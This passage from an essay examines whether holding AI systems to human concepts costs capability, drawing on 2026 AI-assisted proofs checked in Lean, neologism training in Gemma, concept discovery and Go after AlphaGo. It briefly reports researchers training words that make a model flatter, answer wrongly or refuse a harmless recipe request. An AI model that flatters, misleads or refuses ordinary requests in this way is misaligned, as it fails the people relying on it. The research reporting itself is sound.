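DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that its model R1-Zero produced reasoning that was often hard to read and mixed languages. When DeepSeek trained the next model, R1, it added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This made the text more consistent but slightly reduced performance.

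That is direct evidence that making reasoning readable can reduce capability, but DeepSeek's finding doesn't show how the loss changes with model size. The reward also measured only one aspect of readability. A Chinese word in an English sentence still expresses a human concept, and reasoning written entirely in English can be impossible to follow. To find a trend, researchers would have to train models of several sizes with and without a reward for clear reasoning, and test whether people could use the text to predict what the model does next.

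### Old and new ideas in the AI proofs of 2026

Mathematics shows that systems whose output is in human terms can go beyond human skill. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a December LessWrong post, describes the leading AI systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. In the previous few months, AI systems or people with heavy AI assistance had solved dozens of them. OpenAI alone released 372 results in October, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found that only 21% of these were counterexamples, which a system might find by searching through many cases, without any new idea.

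It is harder to tell whether the AI proofs needed new concepts. Several mathematicians recognised familiar concepts in them. In *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection on the blog Proofs and Prompts, Roman Sauer comments on two of OpenAI's October proofs. Both used his favourite trick, on problems that "could not be farther apart". The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative, even though a person had supplied one of their main ideas.

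The proofs about fluids also built on methods that people had developed. The Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could break down in a finite time. In September, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with substantial help from AI, proved that it could if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that they had extended an approach by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which builds the flow in stages by adding small, rapid ripples that the existing flow amplifies until they dominate it. Earlier work with this approach had needed a rougher force.

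Alpöge and Buckmaster's November proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, doesn't need an outside force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that its strategy is one of the strategies mathematicians expected. A computer finds an approximate flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and a proof then shows that an exact flow exists close to it.

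Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, combines known ideas in a more surprising way. It builds on an argument that Stepanov used to prove an analogous result about equations. Stepanov's method relies on functions that are zero several times over at the same point. Defining this requires derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. The new proof gets a similar effect from theta lifts, an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. To study the primes up to *X*, it chains together about √*X* theta lifts, or about 1,000 for the primes up to a million. The length of the chain came from Anthropic's model Claude.

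Tao's first impression was that the proof uses the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which connects number theory with symmetry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

These reactions suggest that AI systems found many of their results by combining or extending concepts people already had. But they are early, and experts most easily notice ideas they already know. Describing a new idea in existing words can also make it sound familiar, as with AlphaZero's plans. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to find "clever new ideas" in all 372 of OpenAI's October papers and to use those ideas once they understand them.

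Solving a problem is weaker evidence of a new concept than it used to be. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* in September 2026. It describes solving problems as a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insights, which mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until students could learn them. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce answers faster than people can discuss and simplify them. If they are right, the number of open problems that AI systems solve is weak evidence of how many new concepts those systems have found.

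Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagrees that this is a break with the past. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. So a proof can be hard to read because of its length, even if people could understand every concept in it.

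### What a Lean proof shows about concepts

Alpöge released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, without a readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is a large library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians have written in Lean. The communities confirmed that the proof depends directly only on Mathlib and that its conclusion is exactly Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland of MIT reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the Mathlib files were unchanged and that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

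Every term in the proof therefore comes from Mathlib or Lean itself, or is defined using terms that do. In that sense, human definitions were enough to state the whole argument.

This is a weak sense, because it would be true however alien the argument was. A new concept enters a Lean proof as a definition, which is an abbreviation for a longer expression. Anyone can remove the concept by replacing it with the longer expression everywhere, but the resulting proof may be far too long for anyone to follow. Suppose a proof makes 30 definitions in a row, and each uses the one before it twice. Writing out the last definition in full takes 2³⁰, or about a billion, copies of the original term.

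The 17 million lines could contain useful definitions that no mathematician has thought of, and the check wouldn't reveal them. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean: "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

The check shows even less about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof, because Lean accepts or rejects each step regardless of how it was found. One independent program checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes, while finding it took months of work guided by an expert. Much of that work was choosing what to try, and Claude's internal computation may have relied on distinctions that nobody has named. Similarly, a chess program's moves can be written in ordinary chess notation however the program chose them.

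Records of how AI systems search for proofs are rare. Shepherd (2026), in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI*, summarises OpenAI's account of its September proof for one version of the Navier–Stokes problem. The successful group of about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a solution, and OpenAI then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and checking it. The Lean version came after the discovery, so it doesn't show which ideas guided the agents. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of OpenAI's October proofs came with the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts, and even a full transcript would leave out the computation behind each word.

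A readable paper doesn't always explain the proof that a computer checked. Torres describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one, so people were reading a different argument from the one the computer had verified.

Tao ranked the three proofs that Alpöge and co-workers released in November by how well people had digested them. The proof for the Euler equations without an outside force was readable, the Navier–Stokes paper was readable in a technical sense but needed more work, and the Riemann proof existed only in Lean. The most famous problem therefore had the least readable proof, but this may be only weak evidence that harder results need stranger concepts. Alpöge announced the Riemann proof within days of finishing it, when the automatically written version ran to more than 250,000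 pages, or about 34 years of reading at 20 pages a day. Much of this length may be poor writing, and Alpöge expects much shorter arguments soon. If mathematicians can shorten the proof using only concepts they already know, its present length is little evidence of alien ideas. There would be much stronger evidence that the proof depends on concepts people lacked if it became manageable only after mathematicians adopted new definitions from the Lean code.

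## Adding new concepts to the human vocabulary

If mathematicians adopt new definitions from the Riemann proof, a system held to human concepts will be able to use them too. Most arguments that this restriction limits systems more as they become more capable assume a fixed vocabulary. If people can add to it, the loss from a missing concept lasts only until people learn that concept.

### The case for new words

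Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people need new words (neologisms) for concepts that machines have and people lack. Chess grandmasters can discuss a game quickly because players have developed words like "fork" and "pin" over many games and arguments. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expect that people will need similar new words to understand AlphaZero.

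They don't expect the need to go away as systems improve. Like Olah, they think machines' concepts will probably move further from ours once systems are superhuman.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people may already be able to describe anything, if necessary at length, but argue for new words because long descriptions are hard to reuse. We can turn "house" into "houseboat" or "courthouse", but we can't do that with a paragraph about a building where people live. This is a good reason to want new words, though it concerns how quickly people can follow a system more than how well the system performs.

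A new word also reminds people that a machine's concept may differ from theirs. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give the neuron's concept a separate name, because it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has identified.

They don't claim that people can learn every machine concept. Following the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, they hold that a concept must be close enough to what learners know for them to grasp it with help. This is why the AlphaZero study taught its concepts to world-class grandmasters.

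### Training a new word in a frozen model

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. To add a word, researchers create one new embedding, put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjust the embedding until the model gives the kind of answer they want. They freeze the rest of the model, so it behaves as before when the word is absent.

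Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to capture in a new word what Google's open model Gemma rates as a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained the word on the contrast between the best and worst. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" this word, Gemma refused to give one. This helped show them what Gemma rates poorly, since refusals often got its lowest scores. But the effect was modest, with Gemma giving an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers meant to be extremely good by this measure and 3.2 to those meant to be the opposite.

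Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained a word for each of seven kinds of response, using 2,100 examples per word. Each example paired a response of the desired kind with one of Gemma's ordinary responses, and training made the desired one more likely.

They then asked Gemma what the new words meant. Gemma had never seen a description of them, but it described the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check such descriptions, the researchers put them into requests in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma responded in the same way. They calculated

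(score with the word or description − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score).

The table gives the results as percentages. Gemini, a stronger model, wrote the long descriptions by summarizing Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word.

| Kind of response | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short | 105 | 110 | 58 |
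| One sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattering | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusing | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong | 103 | 127 | 24 |
| Average | 92 | 83 | 39 |

On average, the long descriptions worked almost as well as the new words, but this doesn't show that they were accurate. The description for wrong answers allowed Gemma to reply with a random string of characters, which made its answers even more wrong than the training examples. Gemma's replies to the 12 questions may also have displayed the behaviour they were supposed to describe, so Gemini could have inferred part of the meaning from that behaviour.

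The check also uses a model in place of a human reader, and the two can understand a word very differently. One synonym Gemma gave for the one-sentence word was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and shortened Gemini's too. Hewitt and colleagues call this a machine-only synonym, because people wouldn't take "lack" to mean "brief". In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) found that a model sometimes made up more new words when they asked it about a neologism, which helps a reader even less.

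Most of these experiments taught human concepts to a machine, as does *Concept Tokens* (2026), which trains the new embedding on written definitions. Extending the human vocabulary requires people to learn concepts from machines. In Hewitt and colleagues' follow-up, the closest example was a word for responses to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than a standard answer, a quality no ordinary word describes. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when prompted with the new word, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. Gemma had therefore learned the distinction, but a person might not be able to.

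Hewitt and colleagues also allowed the new words only in the input, so a person could use one in a request, but Gemma couldn't use it in its reasoning or its answer. They didn't measure whether a larger vocabulary reduces how much capability a constrained model loses.

### Naming what a model discovered

Guide Labs tried to get concepts out of a model, Steerling-8B, by looking at the tokens that its discovered concepts promote most strongly. The company identified concepts for British spellings, typing errors, garbled Unicode characters, numbers written as words, and "you" in six languages.

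The company says it can easily find thousands of "novel" concepts this way, but they are novel only in that they weren't on its list. People already had words for all five of these examples. The concepts may have been missing because the language model that tagged the training text mostly described each passage's subject, purpose and tone, which wouldn't usually include a feature like British spelling.

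The list could also have been much longer without anyone learning a new concept. Guide Labs started with 14 million different tags, about a million of which appeared more than 15 times. It grouped them into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 that seemed incoherent, and merged near-duplicates until 33,732 concepts remained. Many tags meant nearly the same thing, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", but merging also removes fine distinctions that people can name. A longer list of existing concepts could therefore recover some of the capability lost with a short one.

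Guide Labs doesn't report how many of the discovered concepts were new to people, and its method would tend to miss new ones because a concept gets no name if its top tokens have no recognisable theme. A language model rated most discovered concepts at about 7 or 8 out of 10 for crispness, much like the labelled ones, but the discovered concepts scored lower on a measure of coherence calculated from the model's internal representations. Neither measure can distinguish an unfamiliar concept from noise. A better test would be to show people examples of an unnamed concept and see whether they learn to predict when it is active.

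### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence of what people learn from superhuman systems outside the laboratory. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players between 1950 and 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo, a superhuman program, to compare each move with the one it would have chosen:

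decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

If KataGo's move would give a 55% chance of winning and the player's would give 52%, the decision quality is 97. They also found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the data. The sooner this move came, the more novel they considered the game.

The quality of Go players' decisions had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply. Players also began to depart from earlier games after fewer moves. Before superhuman programs, these novel moves were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to about 0.09 points.

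Players could have achieved some of this by memorising the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested that explanation in several ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the rest still rose.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game had reached a sequence nobody had played before. Quality rose there too.
- They looked at replies to moves that KataGo wouldn't have made, where a memorised sequence would no longer apply. Those replies also improved.
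- They added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the data, as if the programs had played them before 2016. This should have made copied moves look less novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

These tests make it unlikely that players only memorised whole sequences. Memorised fragments are harder to rule out, because a player can learn a pattern for one corner of the board and use it in a game that is new overall. Players also studied with programs other than KataGo, so a move that differs from KataGo's choice may still be copied from another program. And because the measure of quality comes from KataGo, a player who picked up the programs' style without understanding it would still score well.

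Accounts from Go players suggest that they both memorise the programs' moves and learn principles from them. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews the Go teacher Nate Morse about a 2026 match between KataGo and Shin Jinseo, the world's top player. In one game, Shin Jinseo got through a very complicated corner fight because he had memorised the answers from KataGo. But Morse says that professional openings generally depend less on exact sequences than they used to, and more on principles learned from the programs. One of these principles is that a player can break off almost any standard sequence partway through if another part of the board matters more.

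### What a name leaves out

Although that principle is simple, it is hard to apply because the player still has to judge when to break off. According to Morse, Shin Jinseo could calculate sequences of moves at least as well as KataGo in the match, but could not judge the resulting positions nearly as accurately. He won two of the three games, but he had a handicap worth about 18 points, and KataGo probably wasn't using its special settings for handicap games. In ten years of study, people have learned some of the programs' ideas, but they can't apply them with the precision that makes them so effective.

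Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim point out that a word has to leave out enough detail to apply in many situations, or nobody will use it. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, for example, would hardly ever be useful. A system that has to replace its own concept with a reusable human one may therefore lose the detail that made the concept valuable. Their follow-up gives a rough idea of how large this loss can be. Replacing a trained word with the best ordinary synonym cut its average effect from 92% to 39%, even though the concepts were simple.

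Some machine discoveries survive being passed from person to person. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025), 1,155 people played a game in which they moved through a network to collect points. The best strategy was to accept several small losses early on to reach much larger rewards. Only one of the 600 people in all-human groups discovered it. In 15 other groups, three programs that had learned the strategy played only in the first of five generations, and later players could choose whom to learn from. Nine of these groups still used the strategy in the last generation.

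About 30% to 50% of players in the later generations of these groups mentioned the strategy when they described how they played. Some of the others may have used it without being able to put it into words. The strategy also fits in one sentence and uses only familiar ideas. In pilot experiments, strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves were too complicated for people to learn and pass on. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's discovery lasts only if it is hard for people to find, easy enough to learn and visibly better than what they already do. Many of the concepts that give a system its advantage might be too hard for people to learn.

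### How fast the vocabulary would have to grow

In the theory of skills, the compute-equivalent cost stays constant only if the number of skills people can name grows in proportion to the number the system has. With the exponent measured for the Pythia language models, ten times as much training compute gives a model about three times as many skills, so people's vocabulary would also have to roughly triple. If developers increased compute a thousandfold, a vocabulary of 33,732 concepts would have to grow to about 930,000.

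People would have to learn fewer new concepts to keep the loss gap level. In the earlier example, people can name 10,000 of a model's million skills, and a later model has 100 million. With this exponent, the vocabulary would have to grow only 19-fold, instead of 100-fold.

If each new concept took an hour to learn (an invented figure), one person would need about 450 years of full-time work to learn the 900,000 or so concepts in the first example. A few hundred specialists could divide them up, as doctors and mathematicians already do in their fields, and finish in a year or two. But then a team might be able to understand a prediction that combined concepts from several specialties even though no single member could. The public would have to trust the specialists, much as weaker Go players can see which move KataGo prefers without knowing why. Morse thinks such players have become too confident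 about which moves are right because they treat the program as an answer sheet.

The growth rate of a whole vocabulary is much harder to measure than whether people can learn a particular concept. Brinkmann and colleagues studied a single strategy, and the grandmasters each saw only three or four concepts. Shin and colleagues measured the quality of moves, which can improve without new concepts.

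Go openings give a rough indication of how fast human concepts change. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) compares the first two moves of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then returned to its earlier pace. The measure compares each period only with the one before, so the slowdown doesn't mean that players forgot what they had learned. The pattern suggests a burst of learning, whereas human concepts would have to grow steadily for the cost of holding AI systems to them to stay level. But the first two moves can show only a small part of what players learned, since just 256 combinations appear in more than four centuries of games.
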